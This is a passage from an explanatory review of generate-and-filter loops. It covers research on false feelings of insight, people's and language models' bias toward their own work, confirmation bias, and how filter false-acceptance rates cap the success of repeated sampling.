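Salvi and colleagues explain the advantage by saying that insight is all-or-nothing. The unconscious process either finishes, in which case the answer tends to be right, or produces no answer. Analysis gives people partial results they can guess from when time is running out. The timing of the errors fits this explanation. On the word puzzles, 34% of the answers people gave in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier ones, and most of the late errors came from analysis.

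But Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau object that this way of counting favours insight. Everyone starts by trying to make sense of the puzzle, and nobody can decide to have an insight. If none comes, the person either guesses and reports analysis, or runs out of time, in which case the puzzle is left out of the comparison. Suppose someone solves 60 of 100 puzzles by insight. Of the other 40, they guess at 20, getting 4 right, and run out of time on 20. Insight then scores 100% and analysis 20%, even though the person had no insight on 40 of the puzzles.

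Some of the advantage may therefore come from a high threshold for answering, since a person who answers only when an answer feels right will make few errors and leave many puzzles blank. This would also explain a result from *Mind wandering “Ahas” versus mindful reasoning* (2015), in which researchers told 66 people to use insight on some problems and analysis on others. The participants thought insight was more effective, but they got 50% right with each approach.

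Danek and Wiley's magic tricks provide a better test of discernment, because they asked students to type in any plausible idea, even if they were unsure of it, and didn't tell them whether they were right. The 654 correct solutions still had a higher average Aha rating than the 1,124 wrong ones (66.5 against 52.3). The feeling is therefore some guide to whether an answer is right, even when people include their guesses.

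However, the ratings of correct and wrong solutions overlapped a lot. Of the wrong solutions, 417 (37%) had a stronger Aha than the average correct one, which was rated 66.5. If about half of the correct solutions were rated above 66.5, a filter that accepted everything above that rating would accept 327 correct solutions and 417 wrong ones. Its precision would be 44%, compared with 37% for accepting every solution.

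### Producing false insights

A false insight is an Aha that accompanies a wrong answer. Danek and Wiley had to wait for false insights to occur. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) found a way to cause them, so they could study what makes the feeling misleading.

Their 150 students first memorised a list of ten related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling". The list makes related words like "gardener" come to mind more easily, an effect called semantic priming. The students then solved four anagrams, one of which was a trap. Its letters spelled an unrelated word, such as "endanger", but the researchers had arranged them to look like "gardener".

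Students reported an Aha with a wrong answer on 37% of the trap anagrams, compared with 7% to 9% of the other three kinds. They solved about 15% of the traps, so even if every correct answer had come with an Aha, fewer than a third of the Ahas on these anagrams would have been right.

The students would have had trouble noticing the difference. On a ten-point scale, their false insights averaged 5.81 in strength and their correct ones 6.12. A gap that small can show up in an average over 142 people, but it does little to help one person decide whether to believe one idea.

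A second experiment, with 150 people online, tested the two parts of the trap separately and together. People had false insights on 24% of the trap anagrams when they had both the related list and the misleading arrangement of letters. The rate was 12% with only the list, 7% with only the arrangement, and 9% with neither. For the trap to work, the wrong answer had to be both on people's minds and apparently supported by the letters they saw. Some participants may have reasoned consciously that the answers tended to match the list, but Grimmer and colleagues think this unlikely because conscious reasoning should not produce an Aha.

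### Certainty with and without correctness

In many puzzles, people can see at once whether an answer works, so feeling certain and being right usually go together. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau separated the two with stumpers, riddles that allow plausible wrong answers. In one, a truck with its headlights off is speeding towards a brown cow lying on a country road. There is no moon, the streetlights are off, and yet the driver easily sees the cow from afar. (It is daytime.)

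In the first of two studies, 148 people tried 25 stumpers and rated their certainty and their Aha on a scale up to 100. Correct answers again had a stronger Aha than incorrect ones, at 46 against 28. The researchers then put certainty and correctness into the same statistical model to see which was more closely related to the Aha. Certainty had a standardised weight of 0.59 and correctness only 0.09. The second study gave almost the same result.

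Danek and Wiley's measure partly included certainty, because their instructions described an Aha as a moment of relative confidence that needs no further checking. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau removed that wording and still found the link. Their result suggests that once people have said how sure they are, knowing that an idea came in a flash adds little information about whether it is right. The feeling still has some value, because people were about twice as certain of their correct answers as of their wrong ones.

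Confidence may also strengthen the feeling. In the second study, people who learned that they had been right raised their ratings of their earlier Aha from 44.5 to 50.5. Success could similarly make the moment of a famous discovery seem more striking in memory than it was.

### Transferring the feeling to another claim

The feeling of insight can also make people believe a claim it has no bearing on. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) showed people claims that nobody can prove, with the last word scrambled. One read "Free will is a powerful oinliusl". Participants had 15 seconds to unscramble the word ("illusion"), then rated the truth of the completed claim from 1 to 12 and reported whether the anagram had given them an Aha moment.

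Claims whose anagrams had produced an Aha received an average truth rating of 7.21, compared with 6.35 for the others. The difference was nearly the same in a second sample of 1,500 people. It remained when only correctly solved anagrams were counted, so success at the puzzle can't fully explain it. Solving an anagram provides no evidence for or against a claim about free will.

In a further experiment, some people solved the anagram separately and saw the claim only after a ten-second delay. For them, an Aha moment made no reliable difference to how true the claim seemed. This shows that the feeling affects how true a claim seems only if the claim is in view when the feeling occurs. The result doesn't establish that waiting ten seconds would correct a false insight, because people in the delayed condition had never linked the feeling to the claim.

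The effect of the anagrams is better established than the effect of the Aha. The researchers could randomly assign people to see an anagram with a claim, but not to have an Aha, and people reported the feeling only after rating the claim. Someone who found a claim convincing may have been more likely to remember having an Aha.

In an earlier experiment from the same research group, McGuinness and colleagues asked people to rate the truth of factual claims, some true and some false. They reported that claims whose anagrams people had solved got the highest ratings, whether or not the claims were true. The anagrams had made people more willing to believe the claims without making them better at telling true ones from false ones.

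### Holding on to a wrong answer

False insights do more damage because people sometimes keep them even after seeing the right answer. In the rebus experiment, Moroshkina and colleagues showed participants the correct solution after each puzzle and asked them to check their answer against it. On 269 trials, about 3% of the total, participants marked a wrong answer as right. They had given these answers an average Aha rating of 3.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.44 for the wrong answers they marked as wrong.

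Participants rated the Aha before they saw the solution, so the higher ratings were not a reaction to passing their own check. A strong feeling may have made them reluctant to give up the answer. But an answer close to the right expression could have produced both a stronger Aha and more generous marking. Some of the 269 cases may also be slips, since participants marked 58 correct answers as wrong.

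### When to trust an insight

These experiments suggest that people can trust a feeling of insight only if it comes from solving the problem and their insights on similar problems have proved right.

The first condition is not met in the worldview experiments, because the feeling came from solving an anagram and people applied it to a claim about free will. Webb and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a charismatic speaker whose argument seems truer because the speech is full of small moments of discovery. Listeners can guard against this by asking what they have just worked out and whether it supports the conclusion.

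The second condition is harder to check. Grimmer's trap anagrams looked like all the others, and the students had no reason to expect their usual sense of a right answer to fail on these. Only the information in their minds had changed. Someone who has just read several papers from one school of thought may be in a similar position when a new result seems to fit.

People also differ in how readily they have insights, so the same feeling can deserve more trust in one person than in another. McGuinness and colleagues describe a study in which people with higher originality scores felt stronger insights on a range of problems but solved no more of them correctly. People can learn how reliable their insights are only by tracking the failures as well as the successes, and public accounts of discovery rarely include the failures. Salvi, whom Otto quotes, warned that the belief in insight could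 rest on a "tendency to report only positive cases".

### From puzzles to scientific ideas

In 2013, the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within a fixed distance of each other. He said of the key idea, "I immediately realized that it would work". Grimmer and colleagues note that the proof then took months. The mathematician John Nash believed for a time that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, he explained that these ideas had come to him in the same way as his mathematical ones, so they seemed to deserve the same attention.

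We can't tell from either story how often a scientist's insights are right, and there are reasons to expect a lower rate than on puzzles. Webb and colleagues point out that psychologists developed many of these puzzles because solving them correctly produces an Aha. A puzzle also has a known answer, which the solver can often check quickly, for example by seeing that "apple" goes with "crab", "pine" and "sauce". A new hypothesis may fit everything its author knows and still be false, because nobody yet knows the facts that would rule it out.

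Good hypotheses may also be rarer than correct puzzle answers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 hypotheses are good, and that a strong Aha accompanies half of the good ones and 37% of the bad ones, as in the calculation for the magic tricks. Selecting the hypotheses with a strong Aha would yield 25 good ones and about 350 bad ones, so just under 7% of those selected would be good, compared with 5% of all the hypotheses. A filter this weak would leave nearly all the testing still to do. Nobody has measured these rates for scientific insights, though, and an expert's could be much better.

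The most direct evidence comes from a diary study by Gable and colleagues, which McGuinness and colleagues reanalysed. Every evening for two weeks, 45 physicists and 53 professional writers described their most creative idea of the day, said whether it had felt like an Aha, and rated how creative it was. Six months later they rated the same ideas again. The writers had first rated their Aha ideas highly but now rated them lower, while the physicists rated theirs the same or higher.

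McGuinness and colleagues expected this difference. They reason that physicists, like puzzle solvers, mostly work on problems with a definite solution, whereas a story can succeed in many ways and a writer has little to check an idea against. In a separate laboratory study, they gave the same people both kinds of task. When the task called for many ideas instead of one right answer, the strength of an insight predicted people's own ratings of creativity far better than it predicted objective ratings. They call this overestimate the "Aha! glow".

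The physicists' results are encouraging, but they fall well short of showing that scientific insights tend to be true. The physicists rated how creative their own ideas were, not whether they were correct. Their ratings also rose over the six months for their ideas in general, so the Aha ideas may have held up for reasons unrelated to insight. The writers were about fifteen years older on average, so the two groups differed in more than their type of work. Six months is also often too short to settle a question in theoretical physics. A proper test would record which hypotheses came with an Aha when scientists first thought of them, and have other people judge years later which turned out to be right.

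## When the source of an idea also judges it

In many loops, the same person or model generates the candidates and filters them. It may judge its own candidates too generously, or repeat the mistake that produced them. A stricter threshold helps correct for generosity, but catching a repeated mistake requires information that the generator lacked or ignored.

### Choosing among one's own ideas

In *The Creative Endowment Effect*, Kim and Newman (2025) had pairs of people review the same ideas and rewarded them for submitting only good ones. People submitted more low-quality ideas when choosing among their own than when choosing among someone else's. The effect appeared across different tasks and remained when the researchers told people about it. People were more selective when they came back to their own ideas after several months.

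Another experiment found no such difference. Zhu, Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2020), in *Creativity*, asked each participant to think of six ideas for solving a societal problem and pick the most creative. Another person then picked from the same six. The two sets of picks were equally creative.

A lower threshold could explain both results. Suppose people overrate each of their own ideas by the same small amount. More of their ideas then pass the threshold, and the extra ones are weaker than the rest. But the ranking stays the same, so an author and an outsider would still pick the same favourite.

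In the earlier threshold example, scores follow bell curves, and good ideas score one point higher on average than bad ones. With a list of 20 ideas, 5 of them good, and a threshold of 1.5, an outsider would submit about 1.5 good ideas and 1 bad one. An author who sees every idea as half a point better would submit about 2.5 good ideas and 2.4 bad ones. Precision would fall from 61% to 51%, even though the author distinguishes good ideas from bad ones as well as the outsider does.

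The explanation fits, but neither experiment tests it well. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, neither the authors nor the outsiders picked ideas that were better than the average of the six. When both groups choose about as well as chance, one could be worse at ranking without the results showing it. In Kim and Newman's study, poorer discernment would lead authors to submit more bad ideas, just as a lower threshold would. Counting the good ideas they submit would help separate the two explanations, because a lower threshold also lets through more good ideas. A better test would count both good and bad ideas, and have authors and outsiders rank the whole list.

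If people had knowingly applied a lower standard to their own ideas, a warning and a reward should have led them to raise it. Neither did, which suggests that their ideas really looked better to them. After several months, people may have forgotten enough about their ideas to see them more as an outsider would.

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, outsiders chose no better than the people who had produced the ideas, though both groups chose from the same ones. This helps explain why Rietzschel's students had earlier chosen at about chance, mostly from their own lists. Their difficulty probably lay in judging creative ideas at all, rather than in attachment to their own.

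### The price of one's own work

Two pricing experiments also suggest that people overvalue what they make. *The Creativity Effect* (Buccafusco and Sprigman, 2011) describes one in which people wrote haiku for a contest with a $50 prize. The writers named the lowest price at which they would sell their chance of winning, and bidders said what they would pay for it. The writers valued their chances at $20.05, while the bidders valued them at $9.21.

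A third group had written nothing but received the chance attached to someone else's poem. They asked for about as much as the authors did, so the gap may come from owning the chance and not from having written the poem. Economists call this the endowment effect, in which people ask more for something they own than others will pay for it.

Buccafusco and Sprigman suspected that people take little pride in a haiku written in five or ten minutes, so they repeated the experiment with 20 art students and their paintings. The paintings competed in two groups of ten, with a $100 prize for the best in each group. Forty law students took part as owners or buyers. A painting's chance of winning was worth $10 on average, but the painters asked for $74.53, the owners $40.67, and the buyers offered $17.88.

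This time the makers did ask for more than the owners. The researchers attributed this to excessive optimism about the quality of the work, since neither hours of work nor emotional attachment predicted a painter's price. But a person's role still made a large difference to the price after the researchers controlled for how good the person thought the painting was and how likely to win, so optimism, at least as they measured it, doesn't fully explain the gap. The painters were also art students who had picked which painting to enter, while the other participants were law students, so the groups differed in more than who had made the work.

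Each person priced only one work, so these experiments can't show whether people are bad at ranking their own works. They do raise the question of whether ownership could explain the results of *The Creative Endowment Effect*, where people had both thought of and owned their ideas. If ownership is enough to make people judge an idea generously, a manager who adopts a colleague's idea could become as lenient about it as the colleague.

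### The dispute over self-preference in models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than its quality justifies. It is hard to measure in language models because a strong model that often picks its own answer may be right to do so. Researchers therefore began to count only cases where the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this count is still misleading. A model that got a question wrong is probably bad at judging answers to it, and may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To check this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and had the judge compare that with the better answer. They measured self-preference as the extra probability that the judge gave to its own wrong answer compared with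 the other model's.

In 37,448 comparisons based on the designs of four earlier studies, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier method measured. The share varied widely between models and tasks.

| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
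| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Larger models tended to keep more of their measured bias. On the general-knowledge test, 7 of 11 models still showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers. But strong models make few mistakes, so some of these figures rest on little data. The figure for Qwen2.5 72B comes from only 20 problems.

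Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 89.6% to the judge's uncertainty on hard questions. But a judge that is confident in the same misconception as another model would also choose that model's wrong answer, and the control would subtract those cases too. The judges' votes were about as uncertain when they judged their own answers as when they judged another model's, which fits either explanation. Under both explanations, the filter accepts wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B has no measurable self-preference in mathematics, but it would choose another model's wrong answer over a better one about 36% of the time.

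Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers of equal quality in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it consistently chose a designated answer when comparing answers from two other models.

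Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. A model with almost no bias can still be a poor judge. Llama 3.2 3B's bias was almost exactly zero because its choice nearly always changed with the order of the answers. It consistently chose its own answer in fewer than 1% of pairs, and its baseline was also below 1%.

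Yang and colleagues intended the subtraction to remove a judge's general biases, such as favouring long answers. It can't fully do this, because the baseline contains only other models' answers. A judge that favours long answers and also writes the longest ones would still appear to favour itself. The measure also depends on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identifying which answers are equally good.

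Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* to study the effect of taste. Five models had chosen between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same models had written the model versions, so Żatuchin could calculate whether each one favoured its own writing more than its general taste and the appeal of the text would predict.

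The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of 5 points, so it is good evidence against a large effect in these models, but not against a small one. The preference for model-written text in general was much larger. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time.

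All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the result is relevant to its business. But the data are public, and others can repeat the calculation.

These three studies are compatible, because each compared a model's own text with something different: another model's wrong answer, an equally good answer, or a human description. Together they count against the idea that language models in general favour their own work. A particular judge may still be biased, since some models in the first two studies showed a strong bias.

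Clear criteria don't necessarily remove the bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. When a program failed a test, 8 of the 12 models were reliably more likely to have said it would pass if they had written it than if an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely.

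That ratio alone doesn't show how much of the difference comes from authorship. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it made few errors. GPT-5's own incorrect programs are also likely to involve harder problems than those of weaker models, and their faults may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues do report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty.

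Models may favor their own work less when somebody offers them a correction. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, took 85 drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write in capital letters, and found an edit to fix each one. A program confirmed each fault and fix. Four mid-tier models rejected 15.3% of the fixes to their own drafts, while models that had not written the drafts rejected 20.4%. The difference could be due to chance, and the study was too small to rule out an effect of less than about 13 percentage points. It also tested only small, clear-cut edits, and a model might react differently to criticism of an argument.

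### Accepting one's own wrong answers

A model can accept its own mistakes without favouring itself. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six fairly small open models questions about medical images, such as what a scan shows or which side of the body is affected. Each model then checked its own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

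The researchers next had every model check wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how believable each generator's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for a model's own errors. A verifier that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own at the lower figure and 90% at the higher one.

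This result and the 89.6% that Roytburg and colleagues attribute to uncertainty come from different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict. A model's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, but other models' errors include some on questions it can answer, and it can easily spot those. Roytburg and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing only questions that the judge had failed. The medical result may therefore come mainly from models missing the same thing when they judge as when they answered, with little or no preference for their own work.

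Another experiment supports this explanation. Jin and colleagues had the model retry questions it had answered wrongly, without showing it its earlier answers. In 79.0% of cases it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one, and these repeated errors could not have come from defending an answer it had seen.

The cause makes little difference to the immediate damage to a loop. When the models used their own verdicts as feedback over five rounds of correction, they fixed only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Between 66.9% and 96.0% ended up both wrong and accepted.

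### Testing a guess only with cases that fit it

A generator can also weaken a filter by choosing what to test. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in 1960. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. For each set, he said whether it fit the rule, which was only that the numbers had to increase.

Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both get a yes, and so would any other set that fits the guess. Trying 1, 2, 3 would also get a yes, but that yes would show that the guess was wrong. The tendency to look for support instead of counterexamples is called confirmation bias.

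*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Wason's results and adapts his game for 11 language models, counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two. Wason's participants whose first announced rule was correct had proposed 1.79 sets that broke their current guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong.

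The models had up to 45 turns to find rules of several kinds, such as "all odd". Without special instructions, every model proposed more sets that fitted its guess than sets that broke it, and the ratio of breaking to fitting sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. The models found between 6% and 73% of the rules. Those with higher ratios tended to find more rules, but extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% while lowering its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14. A model can therefore become better at the game while testing its guesses less critically.

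Two instructions that psychologists developed for people reduced the bias. One told the model to pick a property of its last example and try the opposite. The other told it to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and a second rule covering everything the first excluded. For the six models that used extended reasoning, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. For the five models that didn't, the average rose from about 19% to 25% with the first instruction but fell to 13% with the second.

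Jhaveri and colleagues then trained two models on examples of the models' own play under the "opposites" instruction. The models got better at the game without the instruction, and at a different game that involved working out which objects switch on a machine. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, also got better at correcting its mathematics. When it was told an answer was wrong and given up to five more attempts, it solved 60% of the problems in one competition set, up from 33% before training. The larger model's gains in mathematics were too small to be reliable.

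Proposing a set that fits the guess can be useful because it can disprove a guess that is too broad, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets a no. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, for which such tests are less informative, so their ratios may make the models' strategy look worse than it would be on narrow rules. The higher success rates are better evidence than the ratios that the instructions helped.

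### What a separate judge can fix

A separate judge should help most when the author is too generous. In Kim and Newman's experiments, people let through fewer weak ideas when the ideas were someone else's. If nobody else is available, waiting a few months may have some of the same effect. Zhu and colleagues give no reason to expect an outsider to be better at picking a single favourite.

Starting a new conversation or hiding the author's name does not make a model an independent judge of its own work. The verifiers in *Verification Mirage* had both safeguards and still accepted most of their own errors. A different model should catch more of these errors, but Pombal and colleagues found that judges also tended to overrate the work of models from their own family. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference without removing it, and several judges can still accept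 the same wrong answer. Including accurate judges helped more than including varied ones.

Suppose a generator produces 100 wrong answers and accepts 71 of them when it checks its own work. A second model would accept 50 of the 100. If the two models make their mistakes independently, about 36 wrong answers pass both checks. But if the generator accepts every wrong answer that the second model accepts, all 50 pass, and the generator's check has caught no errors that the second model missed.

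Preferences that models share cause a similar problem. In Żatuchin's analysis, all five models favoured GPT-4's product descriptions far more than people did, so replacing one model with another would have made little difference to the choices. Such agreement is hard to interpret when there is no outside test, as when models judge whether a scientific hypothesis is new.

Changing how the judge compares answers can reduce self-preference without a second model. Yang and colleagues had biased judges pick the better of two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. But the method gives the judge no new facts, so it is unlikely to correct the judge's factual errors.

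The medical experiments tried to obtain a new fact from the image. Jin and colleagues had the model answer the question a second time. When the two answers differed, the researchers turned the disagreement into a narrow question about what the image showed. A fresh copy of the model answered that question without seeing either earlier answer, and its observation decided whether the original answer stood. The check caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also threw out 12.1% of the correct ones.

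The same model did every step, so a check can be useful without a different judge. But the procedure depends on the model giving a different answer the second time, and it usually repeated its mistake. Catching repeated mistakes requires a judge that can detect what the model missed, or a measurement that does not depend on the model.

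## How filter errors limit the gain from more candidates

Even a judge that doesn't share the generator's blind spots accepts some bad candidates, and each extra candidate gives it another chance to make that mistake. When a loop must submit a single answer, these errors limit how often the answer is right, however many candidates the generator produces.

### The success formula

Suppose a generator makes N tries at one problem, with base rate p (called b in the earlier precision formula), true acceptance rate t and false acceptance rate f. On each try, the chance of getting a good candidate that the filter accepts is a = t × p, and the chance of getting any accepted candidate is s = a + f × (1 − p). The filter's precision is a/s.

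The filter rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. If the loop submits one accepted candidate at random, and fails when it has none, its chance of success is this probability multiplied by the precision:

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Extra tries raise only the second factor, which can't exceed 1, so success levels off at a/s. Submitting the first accepted candidate works as well as picking an accepted candidate at random, because the order of the tries is unrelated to their quality. Once the filter has accepted a candidate, further tries on that problem don't raise the chance of success.

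With a base rate of 1%, a true acceptance rate of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 5%, a is 0.009 and s is 0.0585, so the ceiling is about 15%. The table compares this filter with two that have lower false acceptance rates.

| Tries | Coverage | Success if f = 5% | Success if f = 0.5% | Success if f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 8.5% | 8.6% |
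| 50 | 39.5% | 14.6% | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 15.3% | 48.7% | 59.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 15.4% | 64.5% | 98.9% |

Over the first ten tries, the choice of filter makes little difference because few bad candidates have had a chance to get through. After 500 tries, the generator has almost certainly produced a good candidate, but the loop with the 5% filter still submits a bad one about 85% of the time. Cutting f, the rate at which the filter passes bad candidates, to 0.5% raises the ceiling on the loop's success rate to about 65%.

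The maximum success rate falls as good candidates become rarer. If 0.1% of candidates are good and the filter passes 5% of bad ones, success can't reach 2%. A submission is more likely good than bad only if f, the share of bad candidates that pass, is below t × p / (1 − p), where t is the share of good candidates that pass and p is the share of all candidates that are good. With t at 90%, that limit is about 0.9% when one candidate in a hundred is good, and 0.09% when one in a thousand is.

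The ceiling applies to a loop that submits one candidate without checking it further. In the 5% example, the filter would accept about 29 of the 500 candidates, and four or five of those would be good. An expert who can tell the good ones from the bad would have to read 29 candidates instead of 500, so the filter may still be well worth using.

### The gap between coverage and success

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how far success can fall behind coverage. The model Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 128 problems from MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, 10,000 times each. At least one answer was correct on 82.9% of the problems with 100 tries, and on 98.4% with 10,000.

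The researchers then tried three ways of choosing a final answer without knowing the solution: the most common answer, the answer a reward model (a model trained to score answers) scored highest, and the winner of a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range of tries, the best success rate among the three rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Voting fails here because if the correct answer turns up 50 times in 10,000 tries, it loses to any mistake that the model makes more often. The reward model could in principle have done better. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the right answer on an easier set of problems, and over 90% followed valid steps. Most correct answers were therefore not lucky guesses, so a more discerning filter would have had valid reasoning to detect.

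### Can a weak model catch up by trying again?

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first used the ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* to argue against the popular hope that a cheap, weak model could match a strong one by trying until its answer passes a test. If a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first try, but only 80% of the weak model's accepted answers are right, the weak model can't catch up even with unlimited free tries.

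One test of the argument used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Each task's original tests acted as the filter, and a much larger set of tests served as the check on whether a program was really correct. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the larger set. Several models could not have matched GPT-4o's first-try accuracy, however many tries they were given.

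One task was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A weak model's program also turned every decimal into a whole number. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The experiment needed the second set of tests because, if the same tests both choose a program and grade it, every false acceptance counts as a success. Brown and colleagues reported that 250 tries raised the share of real software issues solved by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct from 15.9% to 56%, but they used the same tests to filter and grade the solutions. The 56% is therefore the share of issues for which some program passed the tests, and the share with a correct program may be lower.

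Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm done by bad programs. They gave a model one point for submitting a good program, deducted points for a bad one, and deducted nothing for the number of tries. When the penalty for a bad program was four points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all.

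### Why late acceptances are less reliable

Five tries is the best limit because some tasks are harder than others, and the hard ones are still unsolved after several tries. The success formula alone can't explain this limit. With a fixed base rate, an accepted program is as likely to be good on the hundredth try as on the first, so, ignoring compute, extra tries are either always worth making or never.

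Stroebl and colleagues modelled the effect of filter errors using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They classed 58% of the tasks as easy, with 87% of candidate programs good, and the rest as hard, with 13% good. The filter in their model accepted every good program and a quarter of the bad ones.

On these figures, a program accepted on the first try is good 84% of the time. If the filter rejects the first program, the task is 83% likely to be hard, so a program accepted on the second try is good only 58% of the time. On the third try, this falls to 42%. If the harm from a bad program equals the benefit from a good one, the model should stop after two tries.

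The same pattern appears in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped problems by how many tries a model needed before the filter accepted an answer, then asked human experts to check a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of them wrong when the model had needed two tries, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models also checked the answers and found far fewer errors, judging 24% and 13% wrong in the last group. Someone who relied on either model to measure the filter's errors would have thought the filter was much better than it was.

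Good candidates can also become rarer over the life of a loop, as it uses up the easy discoveries. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, call the result a contamination trap. The filter's false acceptance rate stays the same while new discoveries dwindle, so a growing share of what enters the store is wrong. They calculate the highest false acceptance rate that a loop can tolerate:

highest f = (t × m × c) / (u × (1 − c))

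Here m is the chance that a try produces a new good candidate, u is the chance that it produces a bad one, and c is the largest share of new entries that may be bad. Suppose t is 90%, u is 99% and c is 10%. When m is 1%, f must stay below about 0.1%. If m falls to 0.1% because most good candidates now repeat earlier ones, f must stay below 0.01%. A system such as Danus, which builds new proofs on stored facts, would therefore need checks that become stricter or better at telling good candidates from bad ones as it progresses.

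### Stronger generators make more convincing mistakes

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, repeated part of the work by Stroebl and colleagues and got a result that at first seems to contradict theirs. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the original tests accepted a larger share of wrong programs from stronger models. The false acceptance rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o.

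The two findings are compatible because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. For example, if the weak model wrote a correct program 10% of the time and the strong one 85% of the time, and the tests accepted every correct program, Iyengar's false acceptance rates would make about 12% of the weak model's passing programs wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. The strong model's passing programs would be more reliable because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though each wrong one is more likely to pass.

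The cause may be that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs that short tests leave out. Whatever the cause, the false acceptance rate depends on both the filter and the generator, so it must be measured again when the generator changes.

A filter may accept more wrong answers from a stronger generator. If the filter gives scores, adjusting the threshold can remove this effect, but pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the same threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did. The original difference had arisen mostly because the larger model's answers scored higher,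 whether right or wrong.

Iyengar used only public data, and the generators are old, mainly Llama 3 and 3.1, Gemma, GPT-4o and earlier coding models. The success formula holds for any generator that meets its assumptions, but we can't assume that a 2026 model would have the same error rates.

### When tries and errors are not independent

The formula is exact for a single problem if the tries are independent and all have the same chance of success and the same chance of acceptance. Most mistakes come from applying it to averages over many problems.

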